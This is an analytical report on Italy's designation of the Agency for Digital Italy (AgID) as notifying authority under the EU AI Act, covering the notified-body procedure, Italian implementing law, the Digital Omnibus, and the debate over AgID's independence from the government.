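# AgID's position on becoming Italy's notifying authority for artificial intelligence

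## What a notifying authority does and how AgID was given the role

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, or that identify people by their faces. For some of these systems, an outside organisation must check that the developer has met the requirements before the system goes on sale. Such an organisation is called a conformity assessment body, and it becomes a notified body once a member state has approved it and reported it to the European Commission. Every member state must have at least one notifying authority to approve and report these bodies.

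Italy's notifying authority for AI is the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), the government's technical agency for digital policy, which answers to the Presidency of the Council of Ministers. Law 132/2025, Italy's AI law, made a second agency, the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), mainly responsible for policing AI systems already on the market. Critics dispute the choice of two government agencies. AgID is also tasked with promoting AI.

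### How a testing firm becomes a notified body

Suppose a testing firm in Turin wants to certify facial-recognition systems that private companies use to identify people at a distance. It must first become a notified body through the process set out in Articles 28 to 31 of the AI Act.

The firm applies to the notifying authority of the country where it has its seat, which in Italy is AgID. The application describes the checks the firm wants to carry out and the types of AI system it considers itself competent to judge. The firm attaches its accreditation certificate if it has one; otherwise, it must supply other documents that prove its competence.

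AgID then assesses the firm against Article 31. The firm must be independent of the developers whose systems it will check, and of their competitors. It may not help design or sell high-risk systems, or advise on them as a consultant. It needs enough staff of its own with the right technical and legal knowledge, procedures for keeping information confidential, and liability insurance. The AI Act sets no deadline for this stage. If AgID is satisfied, it designates the firm. Article 28 requires that the people who make this decision did not carry out the assessment.

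AgID next notifies the Commission and the other member states through an electronic tool. Under Article 30, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, they have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it rests on other documents. The approved firm can start work once that period ends without an objection. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the member states and the firm, then decides whether the approval was justified.

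Once no objections are outstanding, the firm can examine its first facial-recognition system. It reviews the developer's quality management and technical documentation. If both meet the requirements, it issues a certificate valid for up to four years.

Suppose AgID later learns that the firm has been selling advice to a developer whose system it certified. Under Article 36, AgID must investigate without delay and hear the firm's side. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The firm has ten days to tell its customers. AgID has three months to report to the Commission and the other member states on how the change affects certificates already issued, and it must require the firm to suspend or withdraw any that it should not have granted. If AgID withdraws the designation, the remaining certificates can stay valid for nine months, provided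 that a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The Commission itself can also investigate a notified body's competence.

Market surveillance is a separate job, done by ACN. If the certified system began to misidentify customers, ACN could inspect it, order the developer to correct it or take it off the market. It could act on a complaint, an incident report or a tip from another authority, or on its own initiative. AgID would decide only whether the firm in Turin was still fit to certify such systems.

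ACN shares supervision with other authorities. The Bank of Italy, the securities regulator Consob and the insurance regulator IVASS supervise certain high-risk systems in finance. The data protection authority, the Garante, covers high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes.

### Why many high-risk systems never meet a notified body

AgID's power is limited because Article 43 of the AI Act lets most developers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. An outside assessment can be compulsory in only one of the eight high-risk areas listed in Annex III, biometrics. Even there, a developer that has fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that count as evidence of compliance) may assess itself. Products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, follow the procedure in that law.

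| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale | AgID's part |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, harmonised standards fully applied | The developer, or a notified body if the developer prefers | Approves the body, if it is Italian |
| Biometric system, standards missing or not fully applied | A notified body | Approves the body, if it is Italian |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The Garante, acting as notified body | None |
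| The other seven areas, including jobs, education, credit and infrastructure | The developer | None |
| AI in products under EU safety law | Whoever the product law requires, sometimes a notified body | Approves bodies, perhaps alongside the authority for that product |

A hiring tool or a credit-scoring system can therefore be high-risk without being assessed by a body that AgID has approved. A developer that does use a notified body may choose one from any member state. AgID's approval would therefore open the whole EU market to the firm in Turin, and an Italian developer could take its system to a body that Germany had approved.

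The EU changed parts of this scheme in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It postponed the obligations for the Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. When the European Commission proposed the omnibus, it cited missing standards and delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies.

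The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the basic sequence of application, assessment, notification and waiting period. It adds a list of codes for types of AI system, which authorities must use when they notify a body. It also puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of outside assessments for some systems, including some whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Notified bodies would still carry out these assessments, but on the Commission's behalf.

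The larger change affects bodies already approved under product law. For now, they may assess high-risk AI in products covered by that law if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This deadline falls about six months before the obligations for such products begin, so AgID could receive a cluster of applications in 2027.

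AgID may have to share these tasks. Where product law provides for it, a body can make a single application under both that law and the AI Act, and the omnibus requires the application to go to the notifying authority under the product law. For medical devices in Italy, that is the Ministry of Health. The omnibus also makes the product authority responsible for the joint procedure "unless the Member State designates another notifying authority for this Regulation". Italy had already designated AgID, without exceptions. The more likely reading is that the ministry receives the application and AgID keeps the decision under the AI Act, but the provisions are not fully consistent.

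### Accredia's part

Article 28(2) of the AI Act allows member states to leave the technical assessment and monitoring of conformity assessment bodies to their national accreditation body instead of the notifying authority. In Italy, the accreditation body is Accredia, a private non-profit association that a 2009 ministerial decree put in charge of accreditation.

Italy has kept the responsibility with AgID and made help from Accredia, the accreditation body, optional. Under Article 13(5) of the draft implementing decree, the Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo* of June 2026, AgID "may" use Accredia to assess and monitor applicants. The choice affects staffing, because the AI Act requires the people who decide on an application to be different from those who assess it. If Accredia examines the firm in Turin and AgID rules on the result, the two groups already work in different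 organisations. If AgID does both, it needs two sets of competent people.

Even if AgID never calls on Accredia, applicants have a reason to go there first, because an accreditation certificate shortens the waiting period from two months to two weeks.

### Article 20 of Law 132/2025

The government presented its AI bill to the Senate in May 2024, and the Senate passed a first version on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies amended and approved it in June by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions, according to Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a note from the opposition Democratic Party, which voted against. The Senate held its final vote on 17 September 2025, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). The bill became law on 10 October, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025). The AI Act required member states to name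 their authorities by 2 August 2025, so Italy's designation took effect about ten weeks late.

Article 20 names AgID and ACN together as the "national authorities for artificial intelligence" and then divides the work:

- AgID promotes innovation and the development of AI. It also sets the procedures, and carries out the tasks, for the notification, assessment, accreditation and monitoring of the bodies that check whether AI systems conform to the rules.
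- ACN supervises AI systems, with powers of inspection and sanction. It promotes AI too, but only as regards cybersecurity.
- The two agencies jointly set up and run test environments ("sandboxes"), in which developers can try out systems under supervision. They consult the Ministry of Defence on systems with both civilian and military uses, and the Ministry of Justice on systems for the courts.

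Under the second paragraph, which uses the AI Act's categories, AgID is the notifying authority, and ACN is the market surveillance authority and Italy's single point of contact with the EU institutions.

A third paragraph creates a coordination committee at the Presidency of the Council of Ministers. Its members are the directors general of AgID and ACN and the head of the Presidency's Department for Digital Transformation. The article does not change the powers of the Garante or of the communications regulator AGCOM.

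The inclusion of "accreditation" in AgID's list is odd, because EU law reserves accreditation for a single national body, which in Italy is Accredia. The draft decree dropped the word, and its Article 13(2) refers to assessment, designation and notification.

### What Decree 179/2026 adds

Law 132/2025 named the authorities but left their detailed powers to a later decree. The cabinet gave preliminary approval to a draft of that decree on 10 June 2026, and on 3 July the minister for relations with Parliament, Luca Ciriani, sent it to the Senate. In his covering letter, included in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), he asked the committees to treat the matter as urgent even though several formal opinions, including those of AgID, ACN and the Garante, had not yet arrived.

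The final text, Legislative Decree 179/2026, is dated 7 October. The legal website Studio Cataldi reports in *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* that it appeared in the Official Gazette on 8 October and took effect on 23 October. The draft had 51 articles and the decree has 54, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026). Article 13 still covers AgID's role as notifying authority, and the division of work between AgID and ACN is the same. The details below come from the June draft, and individual phrases or figures may differ in the decree.

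Much of the draft's Article 13 restates the AI Act. The additions are mostly practical:

- AgID can issue its own implementing rules within its field.
- It monitors notified bodies continuously, with periodic and extraordinary audits, and the audits extend to their subcontractors and subsidiaries.
- It must hear a notified body before it opens proceedings to restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation.
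- The notified bodies pay for the checks on whether they still meet the requirements.

Article 20 of the draft decree also gives AgID the power to fine. A notified body that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €3 million or 1.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% under the AI Act. For incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%, the same as in the AI Act. This second fine could in principle apply to a developer that misled a notified body, although the draft ties AgID's fines to its work as notifying authority. For minor breaches, AgID can instead order the offender to stop or, if the breach is already over, publish a statement naming the offender.

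Money from AgID's fines first goes to the state budget. The Ministry of Economy and Finance then reassigns the whole amount to AgID, which must spend it mainly on its work under the decree. ACN receives the money from its own fines in a similar way.

The draft creates a working group with equal numbers of members from AgID and ACN to select sandbox projects and monitor the trials. The coordination committee sets the priorities, including the order in which developers enter the sandbox. Under the omnibus, Italy has until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running.

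Under the Italian government's draft, AgID would write its own regulation on how it will impose fines and define the procedure that the firm in Turin would follow. Any body that completes the procedure will appear, with an identification number, on the Commission's public list of notified bodies. It is unclear whether AgID had added any bodies to that list by early December 2026.

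## What AgID and Mario Nobile have said about the role

AgID has said little in public about its work as notifying authority. Its clearest statement is a list on its website of the tasks the law gives it. Mario Nobile, the agency's director general, has spoken mostly about getting public offices and companies to use AI, and about European rules that he finds too slow.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Main point |
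|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Massimiliano Pucciarelli of AgID, Ital-IA conference | AgID is waiting for Parliament's decision |
| 2024 | Nobile, magazine article | AI models need clear rules on reliability |
| 12 December 2024 | Nobile, submission to the parliamentary committee on simplification | AgID supervises digital identity and trust services |
| 6 March 2025 | Nobile, CyberSEC2025 conference | The EU must simplify its rules |
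| Undated | Nobile, Formiche TV interview | Markets do not regulate themselves, and regulation must move faster |
| After September 2025 | AgID's website | AgID has a central role in regulating and promoting AI |
| 20 June 2026 | Nobile, interview at an investment event in Rome | The priority is now to adopt AI |
| 26 November 2026 | Nobile, remarks on AI in public administration | The state should anticipate what citizens need |

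### Whether AgID wanted the role

In mid-2024, Pucciarelli spoke on a panel about the AI Act with speakers from ACN and the Garante. The government's AI bill, which already named AgID and ACN as the national authorities, had only just reached Parliament. Pucciarelli neither asked for the role nor objected to it. According to *AI Act*, a summary later published by the university computing consortium CINI, he thought it too early for predictions and said AgID was waiting for Parliament to decide how Italy would apply the regulation.

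In December, while the bill was still before the Senate, Nobile (2024) described AgID's work to the committee on simplification in *Audizione dell'Ing. Mario Nobile*, but did not mention the AI role. He listed EU laws that a revised Digital Administration Code, Italy's main law on digital government, should take into account. The list included the Data Act and the Data Governance Act, but not the AI Act.

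This reveals little about AgID's attitude, because the committee was studying how citizens deal with public offices online and the bill could still change. The draft amendment that expressly designated AgID as notifying authority under Article 70 of the AI Act, *Bozza Em.ti Relatori Ddl IA AS 1146* (2025), dates from the following March.

Once the law had passed, AgID presented the designation as part of a wider mission. On the *Artificial Intelligence* page of its website, the agency claims "a central role in the regulation and promotion of Artificial Intelligence". It calls the law a "pioneering step" and repeats the tasks in Article 20 almost word for word. It also claims to ensure "the ethics and security" of AI's use, which goes beyond the notifying role because that role does not include supervising AI systems themselves. AgID's targets for the number of AI innovation projects launched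 are 150 for 2025 and 400 for 2026.

Nobile's remarks in 2026 were mainly about AI adoption. The news agency Adnkronos published an interview with him, *Nobile* (2026), on 20 June, ten days after the cabinet gave preliminary approval to the draft decree on AgID's powers. In it, he announced a new national AI strategy for that year and said the priority was now to bring AI into public administration and companies. The opening of the interview, reproduced in Zazoom's *Nobile* (2026), is about a planned agreement on digital cooperation with a group of Gulf and other states.

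Two reports from 26 November, about five weeks after the decree took effect, cover similar remarks by Nobile. *Nobile (Agid): "Verso uno Stato agentico"* (Pulcini, 2026) describes his idea of an "agentic state", which would offer services before citizens ask for them. *Ai Nobile Agid* (Zazoom, 2026) covers skills and includes his observation that people had been discussing chatbots six months earlier and were now discussing AI agents.

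This emphasis may be partly due to the timetable. The obligations for high-risk systems have been postponed, so AgID has had few decisions to explain about the firms that test these systems.

### AgID's experience with digital identity and trust services

AgID already approves and supervises organisations in another field, which is the best argument that it is fit for the role. Nobile supplied most of the evidence for this argument in his December 2024 submission, but he did not make it.

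SPID is Italy's public digital identity system. Its providers, which can be public or private, check who a person is and issue credentials for online services. Each provider needs accreditation from AgID, which also supervises them and writes guidelines for the system. Nobile reported 12 accredited providers, about 39.3 million identities and some 970 million logins in 2024. AgID also supervises companies that offer trust services, such as electronic signatures, and can impose penalties for breaches of the Digital Administration Code. It is due to write the rules for IT-Wallet, Italy's digital wallet for identity documents and other credentials, and to accredit and supervise the organisations involved.

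AgID would do much the same with the testing firm in Turin. It would receive an application, check the applicant against written requirements, approve or reject it, and keep checking afterwards. AgID also has some experience dealing with the European Commission. In late 2024 it was notifying the Commission of two further security levels of Italy's electronic identity card so that other member states would recognise them.

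The main difference is that SPID providers deliver a service themselves, while AI notified bodies judge other companies' products. Under EU law on trust services, an accredited outside body audits each provider of "qualified" services at least every two years, and the provider sends the report to the supervisory authority. This gives AgID experience of relying on assessors' reports, but the accreditation body decides whether those assessors are competent.

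The technical questions are also harder. To supervise an identity provider, AgID needs to know whether the provider checked people's documents properly and kept their credentials safe. To approve the firm in Turin, it would need to know whether the firm can judge, for example, if a facial-recognition system's training data were suitable and if the system makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others.

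The speakers at the 2024 conference disagreed about how well anyone could do this. The chair, Daniele Nardi, said that adequate tools for a scientifically valid check did not yet exist. CINI reports that Pucciarelli wanted rules and standards for the checks, people with the skills to carry them out, and control over dataset quality. Guido Scorza, then a member of the Garante's board, was more sceptical. He considered certification under EU data protection law complex and ineffective, and warned that companies often cannot wait for a certificate before they launch a product. Gabriele Mazzini, introduced as the "architect" of the AI Act, replied that the approach used for medical devices might also work for AI. He noted that the US medicines regulator had been looking for ways to assess self-learning products since 2017.

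AgID has some experience of technical testing from its work on making websites usable for people with disabilities. Nobile reported that it had monitored 164,000 sites with an automatic tool, developed with Italy's National Research Council, that repeats its checks every three months. Staff or contractors had also examined about 340 sites and 90 apps by hand. AgID can therefore organise checks on a large scale, but these tests are much simpler than assessing a biometric system, because a website's accessibility is easier to define and its code does not learn from data.

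Nobile's figures also measure the size of the identity system more than the quality of AgID's supervision. He gave no figures for inspections, penalties or withdrawn accreditations of identity or trust service providers, so the submission does not show how AgID responds when a provider it has approved breaks the rules.

AgID's administrative experience should carry over well, but its technical experience covers only a small part of what it needs for AI. It could fill the gap by hiring specialists or by using Accredia. Universities could also help. Pucciarelli mentioned AgID's existing agreements with CINI, although the summary does not describe what they cover.

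### Nobile's views on the AI Act

Nobile supports regulation of AI but wants it to move faster. In a television interview, reported by Italpress in *Nobile (AgID) "L'AI Act va accelerato, i mercati non si autoregolano"*, he said that markets do not regulate themselves and that nobody should let AI advance without any scrutiny. He complained that the EU conceived the AI Act in 2021 but would not apply it fully until 2026. He argued that to regulate a technology, regulators must be able to learn about it and work with it quickly.

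He also saw room for an "intermediate approach" between a voluntary code of conduct and more binding rules. It is not clear what he meant. He may have wanted something lighter than the AI Act, which is binding, but he named no requirement he would drop. That reading fits a March 2025 headline in Key4biz's *Archivio Tag*, the news site's list of articles about AgID, in which Nobile called on the EU to simplify its rules and asked for speed, training and investment.

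The EU's Digital Omnibus has since done part of what Nobile asked for, although its simplifications came with long delays. AgID cannot change that timetable, but it can influence how quickly it assesses firms that apply to become notified bodies. Quick assessments would suit Nobile's preference for speed, provided AgID has enough competent staff to do them properly.

In *L'intelligenza artificiale per il sistema Italia*, a 2024 article for Ecoscienza, the magazine of Emilia-Romagna's environment agency, Nobile called for clear rules on the reliability of AI models to protect citizens' fundamental rights and companies' sensitive information. He wrote that people need not understand an algorithm in detail but should be able to trace how particular inputs lead to particular outputs, especially in fields such as health. He also supported the control and accountability mechanisms in the Council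 of Europe's convention on AI. The article does not mention the notifying role, although notified bodies would examine some of the same things when they review a developer's technical documentation.

Much of the article is about economic opportunity. Nobile argued that Italy must build AI applications as well as use them, in a market where the first companies win the largest share. He presented reliable rules and faster development as parts of the same policy, and did not discuss what AgID should do if the two conflicted.

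### ACN, the Garante and the independence criticism

AgID has described its relations with the other authorities only in general terms. At the 2024 conference, Pucciarelli said AgID had a long and positive collaboration with the Garante and a more recent one with ACN. He expected loyal cooperation to continue whichever authorities Parliament chose.

Some evidence supports this. The Garante approved AgID's guidelines on the IO app for public services in 2021 and on public websites in 2022, according to headlines in Key4biz. Nobile told the simplification committee that ACN belonged to a working group AgID had set up to prepare a new tender for the public administration's data network. But these joint projects had fairly clear limits, and they do not show how the authorities would handle a dispute, for example if ACN found a dangerous fault in a system and doubted the competence of the notified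 body that had certified it.

Scorza, on the same panel, was less comfortable with the planned arrangement. He asked for a clear separation between promoting AI and protecting people from it, especially when the government uses AI. He also saw a problem with agencies supervising the government that funds them. The summary includes no reply from Pucciarelli on this point.

The criticism came up again in the Chamber of Deputies on 16 April 2025, when Anna Ascani of the Democratic Party objected that AgID and ACN were open to government influence. Salvatore Deidda, who chaired one of the two committees examining the bill, answered her, according to the Camera dei deputati's *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari* (2025). AgID does not appear to have responded publicly. Politicians, rather than an agency's staff, would normally defend a government bill, so the lack of a response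 is not evidence that AgID agrees with the criticism or is avoiding it.

The president of the communications regulator AGCOM spoke to the parliamentary committees about the bill on 6 May 2025. AgID is not on that day's list in the Camera dei deputati's *Commissioni riunite*, but the committees held hearings on more than one day, so AgID may have appeared on another. The Garante's president, Stanzione (2025), gave his views on the same bill that month in *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*.

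As of early July 2026, AgID had not yet delivered its formal opinion on the draft decree. If it has since done so, the opinion is the most likely place to find the agency's own view of its powers and the safeguards it needs.

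## Whether AgID is independent enough of the government

The AI Act requires national authorities, including AgID, to act independently, and the government has a strong hold over the agency. Critics argue that this hold breaches the Act and that AgID therefore cannot lawfully be Italy's notifying authority. It is much less certain that the hold is unlawful, because the Act sets a strict test of independence only for the authorities that supervise AI in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes, and AgID is not one of them.

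### What Article 70 requires

Article 70(1) of the AI Act requires notifying authorities and market surveillance authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", so that their work remains objective. This requirement therefore applies to both AgID and ACN.

In a March 2024 report to Parliament and the government, the Garante Privacy (2024) traced these requirements to what it called the "constitutional" dimension of the European rules on AI. The EU law researcher Villani (2024), in *Il sistema di vigilanza sull'applicazione dell'AI Act*, gives a more practical reason. The authorities can investigate companies and order corrections even though they are not courts, and the systems they oversee affect fundamental rights in many areas of life.

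Her reasoning fits ACN better than AgID, because ACN has most of the powers she describes. It still applies to AgID to some extent, because if AgID approved an incompetent testing firm, the firm could let through facial-recognition systems that harm people.

Article 70 does not define independence. It has no rule on who may appoint the head of an authority, how long the appointment must last or whether ministers may set the authority's goals. It is more specific about resources, requiring each authority to have adequate money and infrastructure, and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

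### How the government directs AgID

AgID has its own director general and takes its own administrative decisions, but the government sets the conditions it works under. Prime ministerial decrees approved its statute in 2014, set its staff and resources in 2015 and approved its internal organisation in 2017. In a decision of 20 November 2023, AgID states that it carries out the directives of the government and the EU, as the Digital Administration Code provides.

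Alessio Butti, the under-secretary for innovation at the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, has exercised the prime minister's powers over AgID since November 2022. He sets the agency's objectives in a yearly directive. In October 2023 he signed a three-year agreement with AgID that gave it several tasks on AI, including guidelines on risk analysis and the regulation of the market for AI suppliers. Less than four weeks later, Nobile set up a temporary AI unit with much the same tasks, whose members kept their existing jobs and received no extra pay. It is normal for a government agency to take on the government's priorities, but this case shows how quickly they can become part of AgID's work.

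Butti also signed the decree of 23 March 2023 that appointed Nobile for three years and the decree of 13 January 2026 that renewed the appointment for three more. According to a later AgID act, the Court of Auditors registered the renewal decree on 13 February. AgID was already the notifying authority when the appointment was renewed, so the government was choosing who would lead it in that role, probably until 2029.

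These acts do not state the grounds on which the government could remove a director general early. Even without that power, the government can decide every three years whether to keep the director general, who therefore has a reason to avoid displeasing it. There is no evidence that this has influenced a decision by Nobile about a conformity assessment body.

The government also has power over AgID's finances. AgID adopted its budget for 2026 to 2028 in October 2025, but the budget then needed approval by decree.

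### Whether these ties breach Article 70

The dispute is over whether "independently" describes an authority's status or its conduct. An agency under government direction cannot qualify if the word refers to status, but AgID can qualify if it refers to conduct, as long as nobody in government tells it how to decide a particular case.

In *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), the civil society organisations Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes defend the stricter reading, under which an independent authority stands outside the government's political direction and its leaders are chosen without the government's influence. Italian law already has a category of "independent authorities" that fits this description, which includes the Garante, the competition authority AGCM and the anti-corruption authority ANAC. But a word in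 an EU regulation should mean the same in every member state, so an Italian legal category cannot determine what Article 70 means.

The AI Act favours the looser reading. Article 70 is about how authorities "exercise their powers", and it lets states divide the tasks according to their own organisational needs. Recital 153, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that states may appoint "any kind of public entity". Villani repeats this point but adds that the chosen body must act independently. She does not clearly support the government's position, because she also describes the choice as between a new authority and an existing independent one.

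EU product law also suggests that Article 70 does not exclude every authority under a government's direction. Ministries have long served as notifying authorities under product law, as Italy's Ministry of Health does for medical devices, and the 2026 omnibus gives such bodies a part in some applications under the AI Act. The comparison is imperfect because the older product laws require objectivity and impartiality, while Article 70 also requires independence.

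The best evidence for the looser reading is the stricter standard elsewhere in the AI Act. Article 74(8) covers market surveillance of high-risk AI in policing, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes. For these fields, a state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU law on data protection in policing and criminal justice. Those conditions are much more detailed than Article 70, and AgID would fail several of them.

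| | Article 70 of the AI Act | Directive 2016/680 | AgID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Act independently, impartially and without bias | Act with complete independence | Carries out government directives |
| Instructions | No express rule | Members may not seek or take them | Yearly directive and three-year agreement |
| Choice of leaders | No express rule | Transparent procedure; the government may appoint | Decree signed by the under-secretary |
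| Length of term | No express rule | At least four years | Three years, renewed once |
| Early dismissal | No express rule | Only for serious misconduct or loss of the qualifications for office | Grounds not given in the appointment acts |
| Staff and money | Adequate resources | Own staff and a separate public budget | Decrees fix resources and approve the budget |

In *Commission v Germany*, a 2010 case on an earlier data protection law, the EU Court of Justice held that "complete independence" ruled out state supervision of data protection authorities. The risk of political influence over their decisions was enough for a breach. If Article 70 set the same test, Butti's power to direct AgID would also be enough, and the critics would not need to show that he had ever interfered in one of its decisions.

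EU lawmakers applied that test to a few sensitive fields and used milder wording for the rest. The more convincing conclusion is that Italy could choose AgID, but the government must stay out of individual decisions. No court appears to have ruled on this.

The looser reading has a weakness, because a government can influence an agency without giving it an order. Suppose ministers are embarrassed that Italy has no notified body for AI. Butti could reasonably ask AgID to process applications faster, though he could not tell Nobile to approve a Turin firm that lacks qualified staff. But if that firm were the only applicant, he might set a target of one approved Italian body by the end of the year. The target would have almost the same effect as telling Nobile to approve the firm, even though it would not be an instruction about a particular case.

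Article 20 of Law 132/2025 does not stop the government from instructing AgID on individual applications or setting targets for how many it approves. A ban on either would make AgID's independence easier to defend. For now, the main outside check is that the European Commission and other member states can object to a body that AgID has approved.

### What the European Commission told Italy

Critics often cite the European Commission to support their case. Under Directive (EU) 2015/1535, member states must send the Commission drafts of certain national "technical rules" before adopting them. If the Commission sees a conflict with EU law, it can issue a detailed opinion, which delays adoption. It issued one on the Italian AI bill, C(2024) 7814. A memo submitted to the Camera dei deputati (2025) dates the opinion to 5 November 2024, although some legal scholars give the previous day.

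According to Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes, the opinion included a reminder that Italy's national AI authorities must have the level of independence that Directive 2016/680 requires. They take this to apply to AgID as well as ACN. They acknowledge that the directive lets governments appoint the heads of authorities, but argue that it excludes bodies whose job is to carry out government policy.

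Legal commentary on the opinion focuses on other matters. Burelli (2025) says in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"* that the opinion concerned Article 5 of the bill, which favoured data centres in Italy, and Article 23, on labelling AI-generated content. Agrati (2025) identifies the same provisions as the technical rules that Italy had notified, and reports that the Commission warned Italy it could face infringement proceedings if it ignored the objections.

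Burelli also explains that the Commission did not contest the bill's faulty definition of an AI model because the definition was not formally a technical rule. The article that named AgID and ACN was probably not one either. If so, the remark on independence was a reminder added to the formal objections. Burelli also looked for other conflicts between the bill and the AI Act, and she did not list the choice of authorities among them.

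The remark most likely concerned market surveillance and did not apply to AgID. The AI Act applies the directive's conditions only through Article 74(8), which does not cover notifying authorities. The bill had made ACN the market surveillance authority without reserving policing, migration or justice for a more independent body, so the Commission had good reason to mention the directive. The coalition's summary suggests a broader remark, but no provision of the AI Act would support extending it to AgID.

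### How Decree 179/2026 responds

Italy dealt with this problem by giving the Garante a role. In May 2025, Stanzione asked Parliament to designate his authority under Article 74(8), but Law 132/2025 did not do so. The government's June 2026 draft of the decree listed the Garante as a market surveillance authority. In its opinion of 29 July, the Garante Privacy (2026) noted that this role covered only the tasks in Article 74(8).

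Stanzione told the Chamber of Deputies that the AI Act required this choice. Strictly speaking, Italy could have chosen another body that met the directive's conditions, but ACN would have needed major changes to qualify. He also criticized the draft for not giving the Garante power to issue guidelines in its new fields, and for not specifying whether the state would be liable for the conformity assessments that the Garante must carry out itself.

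The decree doesn't change AgID's relationship with the government, but it reduces the harm that any lack of independence at AgID could cause. Because the Garante is in charge of biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities, AgID has no say over who checks the systems for which government pressure would be most worrying.

### What the critics want instead

The civil society coalition wants a new independent authority to take over AgID's notifying role, with AGCM responsible for market surveillance. In the first version of their proposal, Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes (2024) recommended that Parliament choose the authority's board and that no minister be responsible for its work. They wanted terms long enough to outlast a government, and cited ANAC, whose members serve six years and cannot be reappointed. They also objected that AgID was already busy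 with electronic health records, digital identity and the European digital wallet.

The Democratic Party turned much of this into a bill. *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (Basso, Boccia and colleagues, 2024) proposed an authority in Genoa with a president and two other members. Names would be drawn by lot from those who answered a public call, and the Council of Ministers would then formally designate the people chosen for a single five-year term. People who had held elected political office in the previous five years could not serve.

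The lottery is the most original part of this plan. The government would still write the call for candidates and make the formal appointment, but it could not simply pick its preferred candidate. The ban on reappointment would also remove the incentive that AgID's director general has to please the government. However, a lottery gives less control over quality because it may pass over the best candidate, so the initial screening would have to be good.

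In 2025, deputies from Italy's Democratic Party (PD) argued that, as a matter of principle, a government agency should not manage AI, whichever party is in power. They also argued that splitting the powers between several bodies would cause confusion.

The Garante wanted much of the work for itself. In the March 2024 report, as quoted by Villani, it argued that it already had the competence and independence to apply the AI Act. In July 2026, Stanzione still regretted that Italy had not given it the general market surveillance role, which he said would have simplified the system and reduced administrative burdens. The Garante has much stronger guarantees of independence than AgID, but it had an interest in the outcome, and Stanzione also described a "dramatic" shortage of staff for its existing tasks.

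On 21 July 2026, the philosopher of technology Numerico told a committee of the Chamber of Deputies that AgID and ACN would have to check public administrations and the executive, which determines who runs the two agencies (*Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421*). This is a serious objection to ACN, which may have to inspect a ministry's AI system. It applies less often to AgID, which checks testing organisations, but it would matter if, for example, a state-owned laboratory applied to become a notified body.

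Numerico proposed a single autonomous agency that would consult the other authorities but make the decisions itself. She also criticised Article 51 of the draft decree, under which the authorities must do the new work with their existing staff and money. Stanzione shared this concern, which may be easier to pursue in law than the argument about independence because Article 70 expressly requires adequate resources. AgID would comply only if its existing resources were enough, and the government has offered little evidence that they are.

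Among legal scholars, Speziale (2026) criticises Italy's choice of AgID and ACN most directly. *Le autorità nazionali per l'intelligenza artificiale. Prime riflessioni critiche* assesses both agencies against Article 70 and calls for genuinely independent oversight of high-risk systems. Like Villani's, her argument focuses on oversight of systems, so it is more relevant to ACN than to AgID.

### The government's defence

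The government has claimed that AgID is independent without explaining why. In its May 2024 impact report on the bill, *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2024), the government called AgID and ACN "two independent authorities" and said that the choice followed the model in the EU regulation. The report does not discuss Butti's powers over AgID or how the government appoints the agency's director general.

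The label does not match normal Italian usage either. In an opinion on the bill, a committee of the Senato della Repubblica (2025) asked for clearer principles on how the new coordination committee, which includes the heads of AgID and ACN, should work with "the independent authorities". That wording treats the independent authorities as a separate group.

The impact report gives a better reason for using existing agencies, which is that they already have relevant expertise. Its only example is cybersecurity, which is ACN's field, but the government could have made a similar case for AgID from its work on digital identity. The government also expected the bill to cost the state almost nothing, which would have been hard to achieve with a new authority. These are sensible administrative reasons, but they do not answer the objection about independence. A better argument would have been that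 Article 70 allows any kind of public body and regulates its conduct.

### France and Spain

Other member states have also given AI Act roles to bodies under government control. France announced a plan in September 2025 to share market surveillance among several authorities. They include the independent data protection authority, CNIL, but the coordinator is the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control. In her criticism of Italy, Speziale compares it with France, although the French model mixes independent and government bodies.

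In 2024 the Italian coalition cited Spain as a country that had set up a new body for the AI Act, a dedicated AI agency called AESIA. AESIA is specialised, but it is still within government because it answers to the ministry for digital transformation. If Article 70 excluded AgID because of its ties to the government, it would probably exclude AESIA too.

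## Whether one agency can promote AI and approve those who check it

A second objection to AgID's role is that the agency must promote the use of AI while also deciding which firms are fit to check AI systems. It might assess an applicant too leniently because the country needs more testing firms. Full independence from the government would not settle this objection.

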